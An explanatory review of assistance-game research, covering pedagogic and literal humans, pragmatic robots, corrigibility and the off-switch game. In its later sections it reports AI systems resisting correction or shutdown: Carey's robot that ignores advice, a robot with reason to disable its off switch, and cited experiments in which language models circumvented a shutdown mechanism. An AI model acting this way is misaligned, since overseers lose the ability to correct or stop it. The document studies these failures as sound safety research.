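The two placements are no longer tied. After a side placement, the literal robot gives the low shape a probability of one third, so it rates its two options fairly close together and often picks the one it rates lower. That helps someone who wants the low shape and hurts someone who wants the tall one. A top placement leaves the robot certain, so it makes fewer mistakes. The person should therefore place at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall shape.

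A pragmatic robot that expects this from a perfectly rational person becomes certain of the goal after the person's first move. This holds for any starting belief between 0 and 1, including those below ⅓, where the literal robot failed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the property that makes this possible pedagogic leverage. An action has leverage towards a goal if it is one of the pedagogic person's best actions for that goal and none of those best actions is also best for another goal.

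Oddly, the solution depends on errors by a literal robot that isn't present. A person could reach the same signals more simply, by noticing that only the tall shape has a block on top. One participant in the study by Malik and colleagues described choosing ingredients in much this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that there may be other ways to reach the same solution.

The robot could also solve this example without learning the goal. Once the person is signalling, the robot's best move is to place its block at the side, whichever shape the person wants. A robot that always did so, without looking at what the person had done, would score 2 every time with a person who knew it would do this. A fixed-objective robot that was certain of the low shape would act this way, and a person who wanted the tall shape could still get it by placing their own block on top. If the robot were certain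 of the tall shape, it would complete that shape whatever the person did, and they could never get the low one. The example therefore shows that a pragmatic robot can learn the goal in one step, but not that it has to. Learning the goal would be necessary in a larger task where the robot's later moves differ between goals.

### When one round is enough

The theorem covers games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. These meet two conditions:

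- Every goal has at least one signalling action, and no action signals more than one goal.
- Signalling costs nothing. After any signalling action, a robot that knew the goal could still reach the highest total possible for that goal.

In such a game, the pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot, both perfectly rational, form an optimal pair after a single round of best responses. The proof compares them with a team whose robot knows the goal from the start. No pair without that knowledge can beat this team, since the informed robot could always act as if it didn't know the goal. Whatever the goal is, the person chooses one of the actions that signal it, and the robot becomes certain of it. Because signalling loses no reward, the pair can still match the informed team's total, and they do so by playing as that team would from then on. No other pair can therefore do better under any goal.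 Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is also an equilibrium.

The game can go on for many more steps after the signal, but the robot has nothing left to learn, so the calculation is short. The algorithm works out what a literal robot would infer from each of the person's actions and how a noisy literal robot would respond. It then finds the best actions for each goal. If two goals share a best action, or if a signal carries any penalty, it reports that the game isn't action-separable. Otherwise it returns the list of signals.

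The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the person's actions times the robot's actions. With six goals, and four actions each for the person and the robot, there are 96 combinations, whereas the coordinator in the kitchen had to choose among 16,384 options at a single step. The algorithm also requires as input how well a fully informed team would do, which ordinary planning methods can calculate.

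Many games don't meet this condition because each goal needs its own action. With only two placements, for example, a person couldn't signal three different shapes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with shared signals, where one action only narrows down the goal, to future work. The red and blue buttons that Fisac and colleagues describe can fail the condition even with two goals and two actions, because a literal robot responds to both buttons in the same way and the noise in its responses doesn't distinguish them. The blocks are easier because a block placed on top can't be part of the low shape.

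The paperclips game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fails both conditions. It has infinitely many possible values of θ but gives the person only three options, and signalling can lower the total. For someone with θ = 0.49, the best outcome would be to make two staples and have the robot make 50 of each item, for a total of 51.02. But to get the robot to do this, they have to make one of each themselves, which brings the total to 51. The signal is well worth the loss of 0.02, but the loss means that the pair can't match an informed team, so the proof no longer applies.

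A small penalty in the block game has a similar effect. Suppose there is a penalty of 0.1 when the person places the top block and none when the robot does. Someone building alone would incur this penalty sooner or later, so the literal robot's inferences stay the same. With a starting belief of 0.2 in the low shape, a pair that signals now averages 1.92, still well above the 1.6 for a pair that always builds the tall shape. With βᴿ at 1, the person still finds the signals, but the algorithm rejects the game because one of them carries a penalty. With βᴿ at 10, someone who wants the tall shape expects 1.90 from placing on top and almost 2 from placing at the side, so they stop signalling. The pair loses a good arrangement because the person was reasoning about a literal robot that makes too few mistakes.

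### How rational the person has to be

The theorem assumes a perfectly rational person. For anyone else, the result depends on βᴿ and on βᴴ, which sets how reliably the robot expects the person to choose. The formulas in the paper make it possible to work out how high βᴴ must be before a pragmatic robot answers a side placement with another one. With βᴿ at 1:

| Starting belief in the low shape | Ceiling for a literal robot | βᴴ needed by a pragmatic robot |
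|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 33% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 18% | 10 |
| 1% | 2% | 270 |

The first two values of βᴴ are modest, but the last is large. With a starting belief of 1%, a person who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 points by placing on top. A side placement therefore persuades the robot only if the robot expects such a person to almost never miss so small a gain.

The choice of βᴿ matters just as much. At a starting belief of 20%, raising βᴿ from 1 to 5 raises the βᴴ needed from 2.7 to 20, and raising βᴿ to 10 raises it to about 545, because the difference between the two placements shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot makes fewer mistakes. The βᴴ needed is also high, about 165, when βᴿ is 0.01, because the imagined robot then behaves almost at random whatever the person does. For starting beliefs of ⅓ or more, a reliable literal robot doesn't require such a high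 βᴴ, because its best response already differs enough to separate the two goals.

These numbers drop out of the theorem because a perfectly rational person acts on any difference, however small, but a designer would have to choose them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set βᴿ to 1 for most of their curves, which show the robot's belief for various starting points and values of βᴴ. The curves confirm the calculation for this one game, but they come from simulated players who reason exactly as the model assumes, so they aren't evidence of how people would place the blocks.

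A communication game with the same structure provides some evidence. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) showed 254 people three coloured shapes and a message, a picture of either a colour or a shape, meant to pick out one of them. The sender had no "square" message, so could only send "red" for a red square, but could send "red" or "triangle" for a red triangle. Someone who sees "red" and expects a literal sender should give the square a probability of two thirds, the value of 2*b*/(1 + *b*) at even odds. Someone who expects a helpful sender can be sure of the square, since the sender would have used "triangle" for the triangle.

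People varied widely in whether they drew such inferences. Those who were better at logical reasoning or at working out what others think drew more of them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who learned that the sender was a simple computer program took its messages literally, and didn't even use the two-to-one difference. These people were interpreting messages, whereas in the block game the robot interprets and the person signals. But if people reason to different depths when they interpret, a robot probably shouldn't assume that everyone who signals is at level 2.

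A pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one if it wrongly assumes that the person is pedagogic. With a starting belief of 0.2, a pragmatic robot paired with a literal person averages 1.2, while a literal robot would average 1.6. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in general, pairing a pragmatic robot with a literal person is worse than pairing a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

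### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pragmatic robot one-step corrigible from any starting belief, meaning that the person can turn it to the right goal with one action, however unlikely the robot thought that goal was. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), the Princeton thesis behind the paper, explains the term as "responsive to correction and one step from alignment". A literal robot isn't one-step corrigible if its starting belief in the right shape is below ⅓, and a robot that is certain of the wrong shape never is.

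Elsewhere, the word usually means much more. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for a system that tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, still uses these four demands to define the term. The block robot has no off switch and nothing to hide or repair. The theorem addresses only whether the person can change the goal the robot pursues, which is a small part of the first demand.

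Even then, the new goal has to be on the robot's list. Suppose the person wants a tower of four blocks, which the robot has never considered. If they put their block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and places its own block at the side. If they put their block at the side instead, the robot also places its block at the side, so the person can't get a tower either way.

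Soares and colleagues made this objection to uncertain objectives in general. A robot may be unsure of the goal and still resist changes to how it learns that goal. They imagine a system whose programmers told it to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by saying they were unhappy. The system would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being switched off while it drugged them.

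Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of a similar failure. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on θ. The person knows θ and gives advice. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In 5% of all cases, this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative for every policy the person could follow.

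Adding a shutdown option doesn't help if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey. If the designers hard-code it to obey, the person can advise the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, and the average is 0.9. But if there is a route on which the person never gets the chance to press the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again. The block game avoids all these problems by assuming that the robot has the right two shapes and the right scores.

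The method's speed also makes mistakes hard to correct. In the theorem, the robot becomes certain after one action and is a fixed-objective robot from then on. If a person who wants the tall shape puts a block at the side by mistake, later placements won't change the robot's belief. A robot that expects some mistakes keeps some doubt. With βᴿ at 1 and a starting belief of 0.2, a side placement raises its belief in the low shape to 71% if βᴴ is 5, and to 95% if βᴴ is 10. The more reliable the robot thinks the person is, the more easily they can switch it to a new goal, and the harder it is for them to undo a mistake.

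## Safe and dangerous tiles: do people teach, and should robots assume it?

In the block game, a pragmatic robot does better than a literal one when the person teaches, and worse when the person doesn't. The choice between them therefore depends partly on what people do when they know a learner is watching.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with someone cooking a chicken. A cook who is only making dinner works as efficiently as possible. A cook who is teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat. The paper's model of the teaching cook adapts the teacher that Shafto and colleagues describe, so that the teacher chooses a whole path through a task instead of a single example.

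### What people did with the tiles

In the main experiment, 60 people recruited online moved a circle around a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. White tiles were worth nothing. The colours orange, purple and cyan could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions.

Everyone first practised with all eight. The researchers then told each person which colours were safe and divided the participants into two groups. Both groups earned two cents for every point they scored. The researchers also told the second group that a partner would watch their path without seeing the points, then use what the partner had learned on a new grid. The partner's points would be added to their bonus. After the researchers excluded two people with missing data, each group had 29 members.

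The first group took short routes. The second group visited a wider mix of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth between tiles. They averaged 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 in the first group. These returns are informative because someone who crosses a cyan tile once might be accepting a loss of 2 points for a short cut, but someone who goes back to it without needing to must know it is safe. A standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the second group's paths, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching.

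People in this experiment lost almost no reward by teaching. Extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups scored about the same. In the paperclips game, the person has to give up some reward to teach, and the tile experiment doesn't show whether people would do that.

In an experiment with a simpler task, the reward was at one of three marked squares. Reaching the reward was enough to show where it was, but people asked to show a partner still tended to pick a route that ruled out the other squares early. They did so in an average of 1.8 out of 3 rounds, compared with about 1 for people who were only collecting the reward. The legible robot arm also bends its path to rule out other goals early.

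In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed all 464 paths from the tile experiment to new people, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. The researchers also told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, which multiplied the odds by only 1.14. As in the kitchen simulations, the demonstrator's behaviour mattered more than how the learner interpreted it. However, the other observers were told nothing about the demonstrator's intentions, and some may have assumed that the path was a lesson anyway, which would make the effect of interpretation look smaller than it is.

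### The order of the four pairs

A robot can mistake a literal person for a teacher, or the reverse. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass. The robot starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now gives "keep off the grass" a probability of two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal and took the pavement by chance, the pragmatic robot wrongly concludes that grass is forbidden.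 The same mistake can happen with the tiles, since a person who isn't teaching may avoid a safe colour just because it is out of the way.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs always come in the same order. If U is the shared payoff, with the person listed first and the robot second, then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

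The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic person chooses with the literal robot in mind, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person does.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

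The payoff can be the points the pair scores or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The robot has to respond perfectly, but the second step only requires that the person's attempt to teach doesn't make things worse.

Mistaking a literal person for a teacher (the last pair) is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person (the second pair). But this comparison changes both the person and the robot, and a designer chooses only the robot. The pragmatic robot is at least as good as the literal one with a teacher, while the literal robot is at least as good with a literal person. The ranking also shows that the literal robot is the less risky choice, because both of its payoffs lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst.

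### Both robots on the same demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from the tile experiment. Each robot watched a path and picked the most likely of the eight reward functions. The robots' models of people came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues. The simulated teacher earns the usual points plus a bonus for every step that raises a literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

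With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one, as the theorem implies. With real people who had been asked to teach, the literal robot did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot with people who weren't teaching was the worst of the four pairs, and significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were. The results therefore support the prediction that wrongly assuming people are teaching is worse than wrongly assuming they aren't, but not the prediction that a pragmatic robot does better than a literal one when people teach.

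One possible reason is that some people who are asked to teach don't do it. Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model described each person better. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only earning points better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of those asked to teach better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

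They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two kinds of behaviour, following the pedagogic model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the group best. Even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1, presumably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some of the steps people took. The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, but 90% of the time when each had the α of one of the real participants. People varied a lot, and this variation lowered the robot's accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

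This explains only part of the result, since a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways Milli and Dragan couldn't identify. They consider these unknown departures a better reason to choose a literal robot than the departures they could measure. Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which describes people much better, didn't improve its accuracy.

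### Predicting people and inferring what they want

It seems odd that a better description of people wouldn't help. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of nine demonstrations. There are two objectives, A and B, and three paths a person can take:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations of B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

For A, two models of the person both give path 1 a probability of ⅔ and path 2 a probability of ⅓. For B, the first model gives path 2 a probability of ⅓ and path 3 a probability of ⅔, which matches the data exactly. The second model swaps these two probabilities. The first model therefore predicts better, and the nine demonstrations are four times as probable under it as under the second.

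A robot can use either model to infer the objective, starting from even odds on A and B. Paths 1 and 3 reveal the objective under both models, so only the three demonstrations with path 2 matter. Under the first model, path 2 is equally likely for A and B, so the robot's belief stays at ½ each time. The probability it gives to the three true objectives together is ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. Under the second model, the robot gives B a probability of ⅔ after seeing path 2. B is the true objective in two of the three demonstrations and A in the other, so the joint probability is ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓, or about 0.148. The second model is therefore better for inferring the objective, even though its predictions are worse.

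The example depends on the robot's starting belief. B was the objective in six of the nine demonstrations, but the robot gave B even odds at the start, and the second model's error happens to offset this. If the robot started with a belief of ⅔ in B, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the better predictor would again have the better score.

That can't explain what went wrong with the tiles, because all eight reward functions came up equally often. But a similar reversal is possible whenever both models are imperfect. Suppose one model is badly wrong about whether people set off to the left or right, and equally wrong whatever their objective is. It will predict poorly, but the error cancels out in Bayes' rule and doesn't affect the inference. Another model might get the left and right turns correct but be slightly wrong about which colours a teacher steps on. It could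 predict better overall and still lead the robot to infer the wrong objective.

Ho and Griffiths call a model that predicts behaviour a forward model and one that infers goals from behaviour an inverse model, and note that an inverse model can include a forward model. Forward models have improved quickly. In one project Ho and Griffiths review, researchers collected people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, and a neural network trained on this data predicted choices better than any existing psychological theory. The nine demonstrations suggest that a robot with such a model wouldn't necessarily get better at working out what people want. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly to how well they infer objectives, but this is harder to compute because each step has to account for every objective the person might have had.

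### Who controls the outcome

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to this criticism by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to the person's cues whether or not its model of the person is accurate. They say this gives people more control over the outcome and makes the robot less prone to overconfidence than a literal one.

The rewards in their block game make it possible to check this. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 20% in the low shape, 20% of people really do want that shape, and nobody makes mistakes. The average scores are then:

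| Person | Robot | Person wants the low shape | Person wants the tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's order, with a tie in the middle. The separate columns also support part of the reply. The pragmatic robot builds the low shape for everyone who wants it, whether or not they are teaching, while the literal robot never does. People who want the tall shape and aren't teaching lose out with the pragmatic robot, because half of them happen to start at the side and it then builds the low shape.

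It is less clear that the pragmatic robot "responds" more. Its belief does, since the robot becomes certain of one shape or the other, but it puts its own block at the side either way. The literal robot does change its move, but always in a way that completes the tall shape. The person has more control with the pragmatic robot because its move doesn't cancel theirs.

Which robot scores higher depends on what share of people teach. If that share is q, the pragmatic robot averages 1.2 + 0.8q and the literal robot averages 1.6, so the pragmatic robot scores higher when more than half of people teach. The pragmatic robot would average 1.76 if 70% of people taught, as the fits suggest for people who were asked to, and 1.28 if only 10% did, as the fits suggest for people who weren't asked.

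The share needed also depends on how common the low shape is. If the robot's starting belief that a person wants the low shape is *b*, and *b* is below ⅓, the share is (1 − 3*b*) ÷ (1 − *b*), or 14% when *b* is 30%, 78% when *b* is 10% and 98% when *b* is 1%. When hardly anyone wants the low shape, most side placements by people who aren't teaching come from people who want the tall one, so the robot should treat a side placement as a request for the low shape only if nearly everyone teaches.

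These figures all assume that the robot is right about how many people want each shape. If it believes that 20% want the low shape when half of them do, the literal robot averages only 1.0 with either kind of person, while the pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even if nobody teaches. This supports the reply in cases where the robot is wrong about what people want, but Milli and Dragan's warning still applies if it is wrong about how they behave.

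People can also adapt. If someone wants the tall shape and the pragmatic robot builds the low one, they can start on top next time, but someone who wants the low shape from the literal robot has no better move to find.

### How people train a machine

Most people who use a robot haven't been asked to teach it, so it matters whether people teach without being asked. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found in five studies that people changed their behaviour when they knew they were training an AI system. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the payouts were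 between $1 and $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this lost them money. The change also outlasted the training, which suggests it wasn't purely a calculation about what the AI would learn.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this more directly in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI*. In three experiments, the researchers told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals the participants would make in a later session. Someone who cared only about money should have accepted unfair offers, both to be paid now and to teach the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. Participants rejected the offers instead, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. Some may also have wanted the AI to learn fairness, in which case rejecting was good teaching.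 Either way, a robot that expected them to teach it how to earn the most money would have misunderstood them.

The pedagogic model also assumes that the person can work out what the robot will infer. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) warns against overestimating this ability. People differ in how deeply they reason about others, and simple shortcuts or a single level of such reasoning probably explain most of what they do.

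Predicting what a robot will learn is even harder if it learns differently from a person. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) studied a robot arm that learns to copy movements without inferring an objective. In simulation, they gave it sets of 30 demonstrations that all completed the task. If the path, the angle of the grip or the timing varied between demonstrations, the robot's success rate was 70 percentage points lower on average than if all three stayed the same. This robot therefore learns better from consistent demonstrations, whereas the good teachers in the tile experiment varied their paths to show which tiles were safe. A beginner couldn't tell from the arm itself which kind of teaching it needs.

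Sun and colleagues therefore trained the teachers. Ten beginners practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the path, the correct grip and a speed bar. Ten others practised just as much without these cues. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without them. Robots that learned from the group trained with cues succeeded more often, by 63 percentage points on average with blocks and by 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, that group still had an advantage of 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points with unfamiliar fruit. The groups were small, but the differences are very large. They fit Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers could help people become better teachers, perhaps by making robots simple enough to understand, instead of building robots that expect better teaching.

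### Estimating how far a person is teaching

A robot can estimate the probability that a person is teaching and update it along with its beliefs about the objective, rather than assume an answer in advance. The 2020 paper by Ho and colleagues includes a model observer that infers both which tiles are safe and whether the demonstrator means to be informative. On the paths from the tile experiment, it gave a significantly higher probability of teaching to people who had been asked to teach, but the difference was only about 0.09. A single path seems to be weak evidence of the demonstrator's intentions, so a robot would probably need to watch the same person several times.

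*Beyond Skepticism* (2026), which is about language models, treats teaching as a matter of degree. The teacher's "pedagogical stance", τ, ranges from 0, where they consider only their own benefit, to 1, where they consider only the student's. Such a scale would suit the people in the tile experiment, many of whom were neither purely literal nor purely pedagogic.

A person who does nothing may still be teaching. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts the signals people choose when teaching a robot into five groups, which include feedback, corrections, demonstrations and deliberately standing back to watch. People stand back either to let the robot become independent or to test what it has learned. A robot that took this for approval could become more confident in a mistake that its teacher was waiting for it to notice.

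Estimating what a person has taught may be more practical than estimating how far they meant to teach. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on methods that detect which features of a task the demonstrations covered well and which they left unclear. If someone's paths never went near a cyan tile, the robot can treat the value of cyan as unknown, without deciding whether a teacher would have gone there, and ask the person to choose between a path that crosses the tile and one that doesn't.

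## Asking by acting: waiting for permission and prompting telling choices

A robot that doesn't know whether cyan tiles are safe can ask in words. It can also ask by stopping at the edge of one, making it obvious where it is heading, and waiting. The person answers by stepping in or by letting the robot go on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the simplest form of this exchange in the off-switch game.

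The robot has one action in mind. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot only has a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either lets the robot go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

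### What permission is worth

A rational person lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting earns U or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching off using only its average estimate of U. The difference is

gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because the person can always make the choice the robot would have made. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

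Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting is worth 10 on average. If the robot waits, the person approves 60% of the time, and the actions they approve are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. The gain of 8 comes from the other 40% of cases, where the person prevents an average loss of 20.

The gain is zero if the robot knows U, and it shrinks faster than the robot's uncertainty does. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 10, the gain is 7.6 when the standard deviation is 30, 2.3 when it is 15, and only 0.04 when it is 5.

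Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person's decision with a random event, such as a lightning strike, which would provide no evidence about U. If the robot expected to be switched off half the time whatever U was, waiting would be worth only 5 in the first example, and the robot would do better to act.

### Mistakes by the person and by the robot

People sometimes press the wrong button. Someone who always chose wrongly would block every good action and approve every harmful one, for an average of −8. If the person is wrong with probability e, waiting is therefore worth

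18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This falls below 10, the value of acting, when e is more than about 31%.

These errors are just as likely when the stakes are high as when they are low. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 reworking of the problem, also treats an irrational person as one who picks the worse option, an assumption that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticizes as unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which people rarely make serious mistakes. With β at 0.1, the person in the example would be wrong about 14% of the time but lose only 1.5, compared with 3.6 for the same number of errors made regardless of the stakes. Under the Boltzmann model, waiting would be worthwhile up to an error rate of about 36%.

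For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper derives a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how much the person's probability of approving rises per unit of U. A correction is any case where the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections don't come at random. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections did come at random.

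A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has two reasons not to wait for permission. It has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would have little to do with whether the car was driving well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

But an overconfident robot can reach the same conclusion about a competent adult. Suppose it believes that U lies between 5 and 15, when the true range is −40 to 60. It sees no benefit in waiting, and if it expects the person to make even occasional mistakes, it acts. It then averages 10 instead of the 18 it could have averaged by waiting, and the person can't stop the harmful actions.

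In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so making every robot very unsure of itself isn't a good solution. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn the action's value to the person in another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn that value, and then decide for itself.

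### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person can make a poor decision if the robot has information they lack. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has obtained some code for the job, and only the robot knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

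| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code earns 0. If the robot always waits for permission, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code would average −1, and a person with version 2.0 agrees, because it would average 2. The overall average is 1. Under the best pair of policies, the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 1.75. This does better because a person with version 1.0 would otherwise refuse legacy code for fear that it was modern.

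By waiting, the robot also signals to a person who knows its policy that the code is modern. In this example, the person would decide the same way without the signal. If the robot could also tell the person which code it had, they could make every decision themselves, and the average would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the robot knows, some optimal pair of strategies has the robot always wait. They also prove that if the robot knows everything the person knows, some optimal pair has it never wait. But giving the person more information can make the robot wait less often. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit, the robot waits with both kinds of code. When they can see the full version number, the robot runs one kind without asking, and the average reward rises from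 1 to 4/3. Letting the robot send one more message can also change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In the optimal pairs, more information never lowers the reward, so there is no failure by the players' own measure. But that measure is reliable only if the robot's reward function is right. If a designer has made a mistake in it, as in Carey's example of the sign error, nobody can catch the mistake in the cases where the robot acts without permission.

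### Learning from choices before deciding whether to wait

The original game doesn't explain where the robot's belief about U comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and the longer *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* add a stage in which the person first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the person's utility function, and only then decides whether to act, leave things as they are, or defer to the person. What it should do depends on both players:

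| | Person never makes mistakes | Person sometimes makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the size of the mistakes and the uncertainty |

This agrees with the original result. But if each exchange carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. An uncertain robot whose belief ranges from −40 to 60 would still defer to a rational person if the penalty were less than 8.

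The longer paper tests this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone choices by the person. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty with any of three approximate methods sometimes did, and the three methods led to similar decisions. The first robot never deferred because it treated its estimate as the truth, so it expected every disagreement to be the person's mistake. Its estimate wasn't necessarily any worse than those of the other robots.

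People may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that they can't rank some options. Suppose one flight is cheaper and another is shorter, and a traveller cares about both but has no fixed way to trade money against time. If an assistant insists on an answer, the traveller might pick the cheap flight on Monday and the short one on Tuesday. The paper proves that a rational person forced to choose in this way looks to the robot like someone who makes random mistakes, and the apparent mistakes are largest when the options involve a sharp trade-off. A robot that is certain of its estimate will then stop deferring to a person who has done nothing irrational. According to the paper, the preference data that companies use to train language models usually has this flaw, because annotators have to pick one of two answers.

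The remedy is to let people say they can't choose and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by every standard the person has. But if the two flights can't be ranked, booking one without asking may not be dominated either, so the rule allows the robot to ask but doesn't require it to.

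The paper proposes a stricter rule for shutdown commands, under which the robot would rank obeying them above every other consideration, so that no amount of progress on a task could outweigh it. The paper cites experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A robot with this ranking would accept being switched off even if it thought the person was wrong, unlike a robot in the off-switch game, which accepts it because it expects the person to be right. The ranking has to be built in because the robot could easily fail to learn it from examples of people's choices.

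### Asking what matters and leaving the rest open

A robot that can ask more than one question needs to decide which ones are worth asking. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance games are better than learning the whole reward function first and acting on it afterwards, because a single policy covers both learning and acting. As Garber and colleagues summarize the argument, this lets useful behaviour such as active learning emerge without anyone programming it.

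In the kitchen example, this makes the robot selective about its questions. Suppose it doesn't know whether the person wants a sandwich or soup, or whether they like sandwiches cut in half. Getting the cut right is worth 0.2, and a guess is right half the time, so an answer about the cut is worth 0.1 if the meal is a sandwich. While sandwich and soup are equally likely, the answer is worth only 0.05. If each question carries a penalty of 0.07, the robot shouldn't ask about the cut yet. It should first find out which meal the person wants, then ask about the cut only if they want a sandwich. A robot that set out to learn the whole reward function before cooking would ask both questions every time.

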